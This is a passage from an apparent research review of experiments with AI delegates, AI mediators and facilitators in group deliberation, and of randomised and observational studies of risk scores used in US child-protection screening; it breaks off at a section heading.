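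Players consulted the adviser on about 55 percent of their offers and sent its suggestion unchanged in 71 percent of those cases. Roughly 39 percent of all offers therefore came from the AI, compared with 49 percent with the delegate. That gap seems too small to explain the whole difference in gains, unless players rejected the trades that would have helped most.

The delegate may also have helped players who did not use it. In the delegate games, people who made all their own offers each gained 21.8 percent of the possible total, compared with 20.1 percent for players who delegated and 17.9 percent in groups without AI. The apparent benefit to players who did not delegate is not significant after correction either, but it makes sense because a better offer helps the person who receives it, whether a person or the AI wrote it. Individuals may therefore have little reason to delegate, even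 when the group would gain from it.

More capable models would not necessarily solve the problem. Zhu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast model from 2025, which already traded better than people. They deliberately did not tell players this, and suggest that people might delegate more if they knew how good the AI was or had a short time to veto its actions.

Trading is also easier than a social dilemma. A good trade leaves both sides better off at once, so a delegate never has to give up its owner's money without knowing whether others will do the same.

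### Delegates in a collective-risk game

Researchers in Brussels tested artificial delegates in groups of six that faced a 90 percent risk of losing everything if they missed their target (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022, *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*). According to a summary by Nesta, a research and innovation foundation, groups were more successful when their members delegated, because people picked agents that served the group over agents that served only their owner.

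One explanation is that people commit to a delegate before they have seen anyone behave selfishly, and they cannot change it in anger when somebody does. This might make the group more stable, but it also prevents people from correcting mistakes, which a later experiment showed can matter a great deal.

Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) recruited 460 people in 115 groups of four for *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*. Each player had 40 coins, worth £4 in all, and the group had ten rounds to collect 80. If it fell short, the players had a 50 percent chance of losing what they had left. A player who gives nothing in a group that fails therefore keeps 20 coins on average, the same as a player who gives a fair share in a group that succeeds.

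Some people played for themselves, and others programmed an agent by filling in a table. The table set how much the agent would give in the first round, and how much it would give later for each average contribution by the other players. People who programmed an agent also chose a level of the fund at which it would switch to a second set of responses. They could not change these settings once the game had begun. The agents were simple programs that followed their owner's table and did not use a language model.

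In the first game, 37 of the 44 groups that played for themselves reached the target, compared with 42 of the 71 that delegated. The result depended on how finely players could adjust their contributions:

- When players could give only 0, 2 or 4 coins a round, delegating groups contributed more, about 92 coins on average in the first game. But they did not succeed reliably more often.
- When players could give any whole number from 0 to 4, delegating and other groups contributed similar amounts. Groups that played for themselves succeeded 91 percent of the time, and delegating groups only about half the time.

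The problem was the agents' lack of precision. Suppose four people each program an agent to match the others' average contribution, rounded to a whole coin. Three agents start with 2 coins and one starts with 1. From the second round on, all four give 2. The fund receives 7 coins in the first round and 8 in each of the other nine, for a total of 79. That is one coin short of the target, so each player has a 50 percent chance of losing about £2. People playing for themselves would have noticed before the last round that the fund would end up a coin short, and one of them could have added it.

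Delegation also left members of the same group with more unequal amounts, because an agent that contributed a lot could keep making up for one that contributed little through all ten rounds. In this experiment, people with delegates were at least as willing to contribute, but their groups were less fair and, with the finer choice of contributions, less successful.

Terrucha and colleagues then had the same groups play an unexpected second game, before which people could reprogram their agents. Delegating players whose group had failed raised their contributions. Among groups that played for themselves, those that had failed gave much less than those that had succeeded, but only seven had failed, too few for a firm conclusion. Perhaps people who delegate see a low contribution as a programming mistake rather than a betrayal. They had some reason to think so, since they could see how the others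 had programmed their agents. Only 16 of the 284 delegating players had programmed an agent that, after the first round, gave the same amount whatever the others did.

The two Brussels experiments do not necessarily contradict each other. Six people find it harder to coordinate than four, and a 90 percent risk of loss gives them a much stronger reason to try. Delegation may help groups that would coordinate badly without it and hinder those that would coordinate well. But the researchers cannot tell which change mattered, because the experiments differed in group size, risk and, for some groups, the choice of contributions.

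Tom Lenaerts, who led the later study, said in a statement from his university, VUB in Brussels, that delegation works only if people keep thinking about how they configure their agents. Letting owners step in near the end could prevent many near misses, but it would also weaken the commitment that was supposed to make delegation useful, because an owner angry with the others could step in to give less. Owners could instead instruct a language model to make up any shortfall in the last round, but if all four agents had that instruction, they would need a way to agree on who pays.

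### When other people may be using AI

AI could change a group's decisions even through members who never use it. Someone who suspects that the others are asking a chatbot for advice may expect them to be more calculating, and so cooperate less. In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube designed a paid experiment to test this. Participants are not allowed to use AI themselves, and the researchers vary whether other group members are allowed to consult it. If only that permission differs, any change in participants' behavior must come from their beliefs about the others.

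They use a public goods game and a weakest-link game, in which everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. Similarly, a dyke protects a village only as well as its lowest section. Suppose each player chooses an effort from 1 to 7, pays one coin per unit, and receives two coins for each unit of the lowest effort in the group. If everyone chooses 7, each player gains 7 coins. If one player chooses 3 and the rest choose 7, that player gains 3 coins and the others lose one each.

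In a public goods game, a belief that others are selfish mainly affects people who would give if others gave. In the weakest-link game, beliefs about others affect even a completely self-interested player, who should match the lowest effort they expect. A false rumour that AI makes people lazy could therefore lower everyone's effort, which would make the rumour look true.

A related experiment suggests that people pay more attention to how others behave than to whether they are human or AI. In *Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) had 236 people play public goods games in groups that included a bot. Labelling the bot as a human or an AI made no significant difference to cooperation. But the players could watch how their group behaved over several rounds. People who vote once in a referendum, or decide whether to sign a treaty, have to rely much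 more on what they expect others to do.

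## AI mediators in group deliberation, and whether people accept the result

Players in most of these games had to guess what the others were thinking. Deliberation lets people find out, because they explain their views and hear objections before they decide. France, Canada and Iceland have used citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected members of the public discuss a national question. However, an assembly can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and often has room for only 100 to 200 people.

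The political scientist James Fishkin describes a trilemma between equality, broad participation and thoughtful discussion. An election gives everyone an equal vote but does not require discussion. An online forum lets huge numbers of people talk, but organised groups can dominate it. An assembly is equal and thoughtful but small. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, consider whether AI could make it easier to have all three.

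The voting platform Polis lets many people take part by keeping each contribution short. Participants write statements, and others vote to agree, disagree or pass. The software then groups people who vote alike and looks for statements with support in every group. In 2015, civic technologists in Taiwan used it with government backing to consult the public on rules for Uber.

Suppose participants split into a group of 80 and a group of 20. If 95 percent of the large group and 10 percent of the small one agree with a divisive statement, it has the support of 78 percent of all participants. In a simple count, it would beat a statement that 70 percent of each group accepts. Polis can instead multiply the two groups' levels of agreement, which gives 0.095 for the divisive statement and 0.49 for the shared one. This protects a minority, but only if the software identifies it as a group. Votes also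 give little information about people's reasons. Two people may both reject a fuel tax, one because it would hurt poor drivers and the other because it is too low to cut emissions.

### How the Habermas Machine works

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine uses people's reasons to write a joint statement for them. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who in their summary held that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. The members of a group, usually five people, never talk to one another. They communicate only with the machine:

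1. Each member takes five minutes to write a private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model uses the opinions to draft many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the group sees the drafts that do best.
5. The members rank these drafts themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
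6. Each member writes a private critique of the winner.
7. The machine drafts revised statements from the opinions, the winner and the critiques. The members rank these too, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The whole round takes about 15 minutes. The designers trained the drafting model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the predicting model on participants' rankings. The system is therefore optimized to produce statements that participants endorse. It cannot check facts, so if a group holds false beliefs, the system may produce a well-written statement that repeats them.

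Many drafts resemble one another, so the voting rule must prevent similar ones from splitting the vote. Suppose four of seven people favour a compromise and three favour a rival draft. If two nearly identical versions of the compromise get two first choices each, the rival wins a simple count with three. The machine uses the Schulze method, which compares the drafts in pairs, so each version of the compromise beats the rival by four votes to three. If the results form a circle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method gives priority to the clearer victories.

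### What happened in the British groups

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom, most of them recruited online. Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and randomly making one member of each the mediator. These mediators received training, and they earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants still preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time.

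The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but members endorsed them more strongly even after the researchers controlled for length. Outside judges found them clearer and more informative, but saw no reliable difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The human mediators were amateurs and could not revise their statements after hearing critiques, so the experiment does not show that the machine would do better than a professional.

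Critiques improved the machine's statements. Participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 percent of the time. In a separate test, they ranked revisions that used their critiques above revisions written without the critiques, so the extra effort they had put in does not explain the preference.

The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's percentage of the group from the larger side's. A five-person group scores 20 if it splits three to two, 60 if it splits four to one, and 100 if it is unanimous. After mediation the average score rose by about 8 points, equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 percent.

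Division did not fall among 372 other people who only read and rated one another's opinions. However, views also converged in rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's statement, so the benefit may come from having a mediator who looks for common ground, whether human or AI.

The results for minorities were mixed. The researchers used software to place each text on a line from "disagree" to "agree" and estimated how much the minority's opinions had influenced the group statement. Minorities made up 29 percent of members on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29 percent in the first statement and 36 percent in the revised one. If everyone in the minority stood at 0 on this line and everyone in the majority at 100, the first statement would be at 71 and the revised one at 64.

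Although the machine gave minorities extra weight in the text, people's own views moved more often toward the majority. In groups that began with a disagreement, the majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26 percent. A statement's position on a line also doesn't show whether it included the minority's best argument.

Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the British population in age, ethnicity, region and other characteristics. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in 2023 and discussed nine questions, on subjects such as immigration, childcare and climate change. Support for a higher minimum wage rose from 77 to 85 percent, and support for reaching net zero emissions from 75 to 80 percent, though the statistical evidence for both changes was weak. The evidence was stronger for a rise in support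 for reducing the number of people in prison, from 60 to 75 percent. Views on Brexit did not change. Every group used the AI mediator, so some of these shifts could have come from thinking about the questions for an hour rather than from the mediator.

### From five people to a thousand

A human mediator can handle five opinions but can't read a thousand and quickly write a fair summary. In their 2026 assessment, Tessler and colleagues suggest that an AI mediator work in stages. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The AI would write a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and finally one for the whole group. Residents could inspect all 111 statements to see how their views were treated at each stage.

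This makes checking easier, but it could repeatedly disadvantage a minority. If a view has two supporters at every table and each table's statement leaves it out, the later stages never receive it, even though 200 people hold it in total. Nobody has yet tested the method on real groups. Tessler and colleagues also warn that statements for very large groups may become too bland to be useful, or include opinions that nobody expressed.

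The simulated election counts everyone's predicted ranking equally, but the predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express themselves. Participants can also misstate their opinions to influence the result. They had little reason to do so in an experiment, but a trade association that stood to lose millions from a new rule would have a strong incentive.

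AI may also help some of these people take part by simplifying what they have to read. A mediator that weighs everyone's opinion equally does little for people who cannot understand the question. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, describes iDem, a European project that simplifies official language for migrants, older people and people with intellectual disabilities. Its software turned a sentence about "life expectancy at birth" into one about how long babies could expect to live. In a test on documents from the European Parliament and the United Nations, 92 to 96 percent of sentences needed simplifying.

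There is less evidence from real use. Tessler and colleagues cite a study of Stanford University's online deliberation platform in which participants rated discussions with an automated moderator about as highly as those with a human moderator. But this kind of moderator mainly makes sure everyone gets a turn to speak, and does not write the group's position.

### Whether agreement is the right goal

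The Habermas Machine has drawn objections from scholars of deliberative democracy, the theory that public decisions get their authority from reasoned argument among equals. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, call the machine "deliberation without citizens". They argue that Habermas treated consensus as a precondition for the right kind of discussion, not as something deliberation should be organised to produce. In their view, people who use the machine change their minds because an algorithm has calculated what they will find acceptable, not because anyone has answered their arguments.

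In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement an AI mediator produces and whether that agreement includes everyone's moral views. According to Zaghouani's *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe also holds that in deliberation people must be able to contest how others represent their views.

Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground need not mean consensus. A group could agree that emissions must fall and that rural drivers need help, while recording that it remains divided over a carbon tax. People may also endorse a statement that does not match their own view because they think it describes the discussion fairly. Producing such statements is a reasonable goal for a mediator, but the designers trained the 2024 machine to maximise endorsement and did not separately reward it for stating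 disagreements clearly.

The experiments only partly address the complaint that participants don't argue with one another. Mediation reduced division more than reading other people's opinions did, but participants didn't speak to one another in either set of groups. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people who meet in person can build trust and empathy, which may matter when they have to carry out what they agreed.

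AI can also help people argue without trying to get them to agree. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave one person in a divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested ways to word messages, which the person could accept, change or ignore. The other person rated the conversation more highly. Both became more willing to let political opponents express their views, but their policy positions did not change.

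A broader objection is that such tools take politics out of public decisions. Oleart and Palomo Hernández argue that small assemblies treat citizens as separate individuals and leave out the unions, parties and movements through which people with little power can act together. Better technology makes the problem look like a technical one of cost and scale. At one European Citizens' Panel, organisers used AI to create portraits of typical people a policy was meant to help. Several portraits showed women of colour, who were mostly missing from the panel.

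*Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) adds that the machine's designers controlled the agenda. A language model generated the questions, and the designers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. This was sensible in an experiment, but a government could use the same power to exclude questions about a rent freeze or a wealth tax. Palomo Hernández also suspects that the research serves Google's interests by making AI look beneficial, which could weaken demands for regulation. That is a reason to test the results independently, though it does not show that they are wrong.

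Organisations could use an AI mediator too. Tessler and colleagues suggest that parties could use one to negotiate the text of a law, which would bring back some of the collective actors that Oleart and Palomo Hernández say are missing. But a text that both sides endorse can still reflect unequal power. Tenants who will lose their homes without an agreement may accept terms they consider unjust, and giving their rankings equal weight would not help them.

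Zaghouani proposes a design, still untested, that would meet some of these objections. Each summary would have to name unresolved conflicts, participants could challenge any clause that misrepresented them, and nothing would take effect until people approved it. The system would check whether a contribution had influenced a clause by rewriting the statement without that contribution and comparing the two versions.

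### An AI facilitator in a live discussion

A language model can also join a group's conversation, whereas the Habermas Machine keeps participants apart. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three people completed three rounds of a charity task. In each round, the members privately divided a budget between three charities, discussed it in a text chat for five minutes, and divided it again. The researchers donated $7,200 to nine charities, giving more weight to groups whose members agreed.

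In the larger of two experiments, 675 people tried three kinds of discussion in random order: one without a facilitator, one in which an AI summarised the conversation, and one in which an AI intervened to address problems such as agreement without reasons. Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement. Most groups agreed closely after talking anyway, so there was little room for improvement.

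The AI affected where the money went. Compared with groups that had no facilitator, people gave the Global Fund for Women 3.8 percentage points less with the summarising AI and 5.5 points less with the more active one. If a charity would otherwise have received a third of the budget, a loss of 5.5 points would cut its share by about a sixth. Parisi and colleagues did not design the study to test for such shifts, so any shifts it found need confirmation, but this one was large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

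Nobody had instructed the AI to favour or oppose any charity. The chat records suggest that it often repeated splits that members had proposed, including unusual ones. If one member suggests giving a charity nothing and a facilitator lists this as an option, the others may take it more seriously. An operator who checked only whether groups agreed would not notice any effect.

Participants nevertheless preferred discussions with a facilitator, and many of them explained that it made sure everyone was heard. The measurements do not support this:

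| | No facilitator | Summarising AI | More active AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from the three people | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality in number of messages (variance) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard and understood during the discussion" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Satisfaction with the outcome (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Parisi and colleagues call this an illusion of inclusion. They also write that people trusted the process more when the AI was influencing the outcome, but their questionnaire did not ask about trust. Their evidence is that people preferred a facilitator, a preference that may partly reflect novelty. People who cared more about how the money was divided were less likely to prefer a discussion without a facilitator. The people with the most interest in a fair process may therefore be the most willing to accept a facilitator that changes the result.

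### Accepting a decision after losing

Even a good discussion usually leaves some people on the losing side. Political scientists call their willingness to accept the decision as legitimate "losers' consent." In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether hearing about other people's lives can increase it.

The study had 181 participants in the United States, all with at least a year of work experience. About half first talked to an AI interviewer for around 45 minutes about their lives and their views on work. All participants then voted on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and a strong preference for domestic applicants over foreign ones.

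Before learning the result, about half of the participants explored a chart of people who had given interviews. A language model had estimated each person's support for the proposal from the interview, with an average accuracy of 82 percent. These participants had to open three profiles, one each for low, medium and high support. In each profile, they could read about the person's experiences related to the proposal and listen to recordings. The other participants saw only the result.

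The researchers made sure that everyone lost every vote. Someone who supported the $30 minimum wage read that it had failed, and an opponent read that it had passed. The charts showed a selection of profiles that matched the invented result. Among people who had not been interviewed, the chart had these effects:

| Outcome | Effect in standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of how the group decided | +0.77 | below 0.001 |
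| Trust in the decision | +0.71 | below 0.001 |
| Willingness to comply | +0.34 | 0.06 |
| Sense that one's input mattered | +0.29 | 0.06 |
| Support for the policy | +0.10 | 0.32 |

An effect of 0.71 standard deviations is large enough to move a person with average trust above about three-quarters of those who saw only the result. The effect on willingness to comply, which matters most to a government, was about half as large and just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. People also came to see others as more rational and more worthy of respect, but did not become reliably more curious about them or more willing to talk to them.

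The full system raised trust less. Among people who had given an interview, the chart raised it by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested in the process and so reacted more strongly to losing. The interview did make people feel more heard, but one interviewee said, "if it failed... I wouldn't feel that I was heard". A government that asks people for their stories may raise expectations that it then fails to meet.

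The comparison also made it easy to find a benefit, because people who did not see the chart got almost no explanation. A page of written arguments from both sides might have worked as well as the recordings. Participants had nothing at stake, whereas people on the losing side of a real decision might face a lower wage or a higher fuel bill.

More troublingly, the chart increased trust in decisions that the researchers had invented. One participant wondered whether the vote percentages were real, then decided that the profiles must be genuine after hearing their own recording among them. Like the researchers, a dishonest government could present real recordings alongside an invented result to make a rigged consultation convincing. Meeting Danaher's demand that people be able to examine a decision would therefore require giving them access to the vote count as well as to other people's stories.

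### Sending an AI representative

All these systems still take people's time. *Habermolt* describes a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. Each agent first interviews its user and stores what it learns in a text file as its memory. It looks through the open discussions at intervals the user chooses and joins those it judges it knows enough about. In each one, it writes an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the proposed group statements, and may add one of its own. The Schulze method picks the winning statement.

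Discussions have no fixed end. When an agent adds a statement, the platform places it in the middle of every other agent's ranking until those agents return and move it. Users can edit anything their agent has written, and the platform then recalculates the result. By May 2026, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions, an average of about 15 per agent.

The agents' opinions were suspiciously similar. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, opinions written without consulting the user averaged 0.75, compared with 0.65 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written without consultation began with the same four words. Agents with longer notes about their users did not write more distinctive opinions. The opinions may thus come from the language model rather than the user, although only 33 were based on interviews on the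 topic, and the users may have had similar views.

Adding more agents does not correct a bias they all share. A minister could easily mistake agreement among a thousand such agents for a broad consensus.

Users are supposed to catch such errors. Every week, the platform emails them about something their agent has done, chosen because it might misrepresent them. But of the 91 users whose agents ran on the platform and had submitted an opinion, only 8 had revised one. The others may have been satisfied, or may never have looked. Users have more to check as their agents do more for them, and corrections apply only to future discussions, so a user whose agent has misrepresented them in 15 discussions has to find and fix each one.

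The winning statements were also vague. The developers compared ten ways of producing a group statement and had language models judge the results. The platform's method best represented the agents' opinions, while a single model told to be specific wrote the statement a policymaker could most easily act on. No method did best at both, because naming a deadline or someone to pay gives some agents a reason to object. The users did not rate the statements, so the comparison cannot show whether they would have felt represented.

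Delegation also removes one of the main reasons to deliberate. A person who hears a neighbour explain how a policy would affect them may change their mind. An agent can take the neighbour's argument into account when it drafts a statement, but its user may never read that argument.

### Whether people want AI in these roles

The participants in these experiments had agreed to use an AI system, and most were paid. The wider public may be less willing to use one. The political scientists Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,850 people in Germany about using AI for various tasks in deliberation. Sharoff reports that respondents were less willing to take part when AI facilitated the discussion, especially if they were already sceptical of AI.

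Those people were judging a description, while participants in the charity experiment had seen a facilitator at work. They rated both versions an average of 4.0 out of 5 on whether the facilitator had made the discussion more productive. In the smaller experiment, which compared three companies' models, the averages ranged from 3.1 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 4.2 for GPT-5 mini. Seeing a facilitator at work may make people more favourable, but people who dislike AI may also be less likely to sign up for such a study.

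Answers also depend on what people are asked, so the support that IE University found for replacing some politicians with AI need not conflict with the German result. Someone who distrusts politicians may still want a human to chair a public meeting, and someone who would let an AI take notes may not want it to write the group's conclusions.

Reluctance to take part can also bias the outcome. Suppose half of a town's residents are sceptical of AI and are half as likely as the others to join an AI-run discussion. Sceptics would then make up only a third of the participants. If they are also older or poorer on average, the discussion would underrepresent older or poorer people too, even if the AI treated every participant fairly. A town could reduce this problem by also offering meetings with a human facilitator.

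## Risk scores for child protection officials

A family reported for suspected child abuse has no say in whether officials consult a risk score, whereas people can decline to join a discussion run by AI. Two randomised trials in the United States have tested how these scores affect children's safety and racial gaps.

### From a phone call to a score

American child protection agencies receive about four million referrals, or reports of possible abuse or neglect, each year. Most come from people legally required to report, such as teachers, doctors and police officers. If an agency overlooks a child in danger, the child may die, but an unnecessary investigation can frighten and stigmatise a family.

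Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, describe how one large county in Colorado decides:

1. A hotline worker writes down what the caller alleges.
2. On the next weekday morning, a team of about six social workers reads the report and looks up the family's history.
3. A statistical model gives each child a score from 1 to 20, based on the chance that the agency will remove the child from home within two years.
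4. The team discusses the case until everyone agrees on whether to investigate. It investigates about 30 percent of referrals.
5. An investigator, who does not have access to the score, visits the family. The agency may then offer services or, in extreme cases, place the child in foster care.

A score of 1 means a predicted chance of removal from home below 0.5 percent, a score of 15 means 14 percent, and a score of 20, the highest, means 48 percent. The model uses several hundred items of information, but most of its predictive power comes from the household's past contact with child protection. The items do not include race, disability or the new allegation. A child with no such history can therefore get a low score even if the caller has clearly described sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate.

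### The Colorado trial

For 17 months from November 2020, a trial randomly determined whether the teams could see a family's scores. It covered 4,681 children, and families who were reported again stayed in the same group. Teams did not have to look at the scores, but their notes show they did in at least 73 percent of the cases where scores were available.

Grimon and Mills then followed the children through statewide hospital records. Among the 3,431 children referred in the first year, hospital visits for injuries averaged 0.21 per child without the score and 0.15 with it, a fall of 29 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for this fall is wide, from about 6 to 51 percent. They also combined several kinds of hospital visit into an index of harm. The share of children with extremely high values on this index fell from 1.6 percent without the score to about 0.5 percent with it.

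The total number of hospital visits did not change significantly, and neither did visits for cancer or COVID-19, which have little to do with abuse. This suggests that parents were not avoiding hospitals for fear of being reported.

The teams achieved this without investigating more families or investigating high-scoring children more often. They seem to have become better at choosing among children with similar scores. Investigators found injuries in about 11 percent of the children they visited when the team had seen a score, compared with 6 percent when it had not. The children whom teams decided not to investigate also came to less harm afterwards, although the evidence for this is weaker.

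A score can help people who do not follow it. Grimon and Mills suggest that this is because it summarises a long and disorganised family history, so the team can concentrate on what the model leaves out. With the score, teams' notes more often mentioned siblings or custody, and whether a problem was new or urgent. Both differences were only about 4 percentage points, and the researchers had not planned this analysis before the trial. But the explanation also fits the finding that almost all the benefits were in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty.

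The score also seems to have reduced unnecessary investigations of Black children. Without it, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child with a below-average risk than another child with a similarly low risk. With it, the rates were about the same. Grimon and Mills explain this with a model in which workers estimate a child's risk by combining what they believe about the child's group with what they learn about the child:

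estimate = (1 − γ) × group average + γ × signal

The signal is the level of risk that the child's case suggests, and γ, which lies between 0 and 1, is how reliable the signal is. Suppose two children, one Black and one white, both have a signal of 2, and workers believe that the average risk is 8 for Black children and 4 for white children. If γ is 0.5, they estimate the Black child's risk at 5 and the white child's at 3. If the score raises γ to 0.8, the workers' prejudice stays the same but has less influence on their estimates, which fall to 3.2 and 2.4.

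However, the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23. Across all levels of risk, the racial gap in investigations roughly halved, but that change was not statistically significant. The trial also had too few low-scoring Black children to rule out that some were harmed because nobody visited them.

### More help for high-risk children in Northampton County

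Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, report a second trial, which covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors who were deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny received a score alongside the usual records. The score again appeared to help children, but apparently in a different way:

| | Colorado | Northampton County |
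|---|---|---|
| Who saw the score | Teams deciding whether to investigate | Supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny |
| Children with the highest scores | No increase in investigations or services | More services and foster-care placements |
| Later outcomes | 29 percent fewer hospital visits for injuries | Fewer new reports of maltreatment |
| Racial gaps | Fewer investigations of low-risk Black children | No evidence that gaps widened |

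In Northampton County, the score seems to have directed help toward the children it ranked highest, with little change for the others. In Colorado, it seems mainly to have changed what the teams paid attention to. The results may differ because the officials were making different decisions. A Colorado team had to judge a new allegation, which the model's data did not include, while a supervisor deciding how closely to watch a case may have more use for a ranking.

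This difference matters to any agency that wants to copy these results. If a score works by directing services and placements, errors in the ranking directly affect who gets help and whose children are removed. If it works by freeing workers' attention, the benefit depends more on whether they have the time and skill to examine what the model leaves out.

The two trials' outcomes are also hard to compare. New reports to the agency fell by about 5 percent in Colorado, a change that could easily be due to chance. In Northampton County, some of the fall in reports might result from the additional placements, since people have less reason to report a family whose child no longer lives at home.

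### Racial gaps in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a similar score, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, since August 2016. It mostly affects referrals for neglect, because state law requires an investigation of alleged abuse. The tool draws on records from courts, jails and other county services as well as child protection.

The tool also goes further than the one in Colorado. If the predicted risk of removal is above 17 and there is a child aged 16 or under, the county investigates by default, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case.

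The county introduced the tool for everyone at once, so researchers can only compare decisions before and after. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) examines 79,725 referrals from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, workers were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral that involved a Black child than one that involved only white children. The gap then narrowed by 3.3 points. Among the referrals with the highest scores, it narrowed by 6 points, or about two-thirds. The racial gap in removals from home within three months also fell by about half.

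Much of this probably came from the default rule, which led the county to investigate high-risk white families it would have overlooked. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted a case as missed when workers closed a referral and a child entered foster care within six months. The rate of missed cases fell by 22 percent for white children and 11 percent for Black children. False alarms became less common overall, but more investigations of the highest-scoring referrals ended without a removal.

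Other researchers used data from the same county and got different results:

| Study | Period | Racial gap before | Racial gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | 2010–2019 | 10.9 points | 7.6 points |
| Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* | 2015–2018 | 11.3 points | 9.0 points |
| Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* | 2015–2017 | 9 points | 9 points |

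The studies covered different years and defined their groups differently. Fogliato and colleagues, for example, compared referrals involving Black children with all others. None of the three studies found that the tool widened the gap, but it is less certain that the tool narrowed it. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the overall gap fell sharply in the first year and then partly returned, although the improvement among high-risk referrals lasted. Two of that study's three researchers had built the tool under contract to the county, which they disclose, so independent studies are especially valuable.

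### When officials overrule the score

A software fault in Allegheny County showed whether workers would notice wrong scores. From the tool's introduction until late 2017, some database searches wrongly returned zeros, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. Fogliato and colleagues later compared the displayed scores with the correct ones.

Workers used information other than the displayed score. When that score was too low, they investigated more often than in cases with the same correct score and no error. These investigations were also more likely to lead to services for the family, so the workers seem to have been right to investigate. But the errors were not random, and the underestimated cases were probably more serious, so the study cannot show exactly how well workers corrected errors.

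Officials may have been less independent when the system wrongly told them that they needed a supervisor's approval to close a case. They investigated more of these cases, and fewer of the investigations led to services. This happened only 41 times, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that officials find it harder to go against a default than a risk score.

According to Cheng and colleagues, supervisors nevertheless used their power to override the default, closing the cases of 21 percent of the children whom the tool had marked for mandatory investigation.

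Cheng and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the tool had decided alone, with every child who scored 15 or more being investigated. The county would have investigated 71 percent of the Black children and 51 percent of the white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. When workers decided with the tool's help, the gap was 9 points. The size of this difference depends on the cut-off, but the workers' gap was smaller at every cut-off from 10 to 20.

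A smaller gap does not prove that the workers' decisions were better, because one group may have a greater need for protection. The tool was better than the workers at predicting the outcomes it had been trained to predict, but interviews with 13 workers and supervisors suggest that they had a different goal. The researchers watched one caseworker handle the case of a teenager whose family had a score of 20. The caseworker wanted to close the case because the teenager was already in custody, so investigating the home would achieve nothing. The score correctly reflected a troubled history, but the tool could not determine that a visit would be useless.

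The Colorado results also support keeping people in charge. Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, they found no sign that this would have protected children better than workers who had the score did. It would also have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children.

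These workers were in a good position to disagree with the tool because they could look up the records behind the score, and many in Allegheny County had learned the job before the tool existed. Danaher's worry about officials who cannot understand a recommendation therefore applied less to them. Fogliato and colleagues ask whether workers trained with the tool from the start would be as good at spotting its errors, which these studies leave open.

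Officials may also stop paying attention to a score. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares teams in a county in the western United States, where morning teams could see the score but afternoon teams could not because of a technical limitation. With the score, teams investigated fewer low-risk referrals and sent more families to a less intrusive assessment. But the effects were small, did not extend to high-risk referrals, and faded over time.

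### Poverty, disability and what the score predicts

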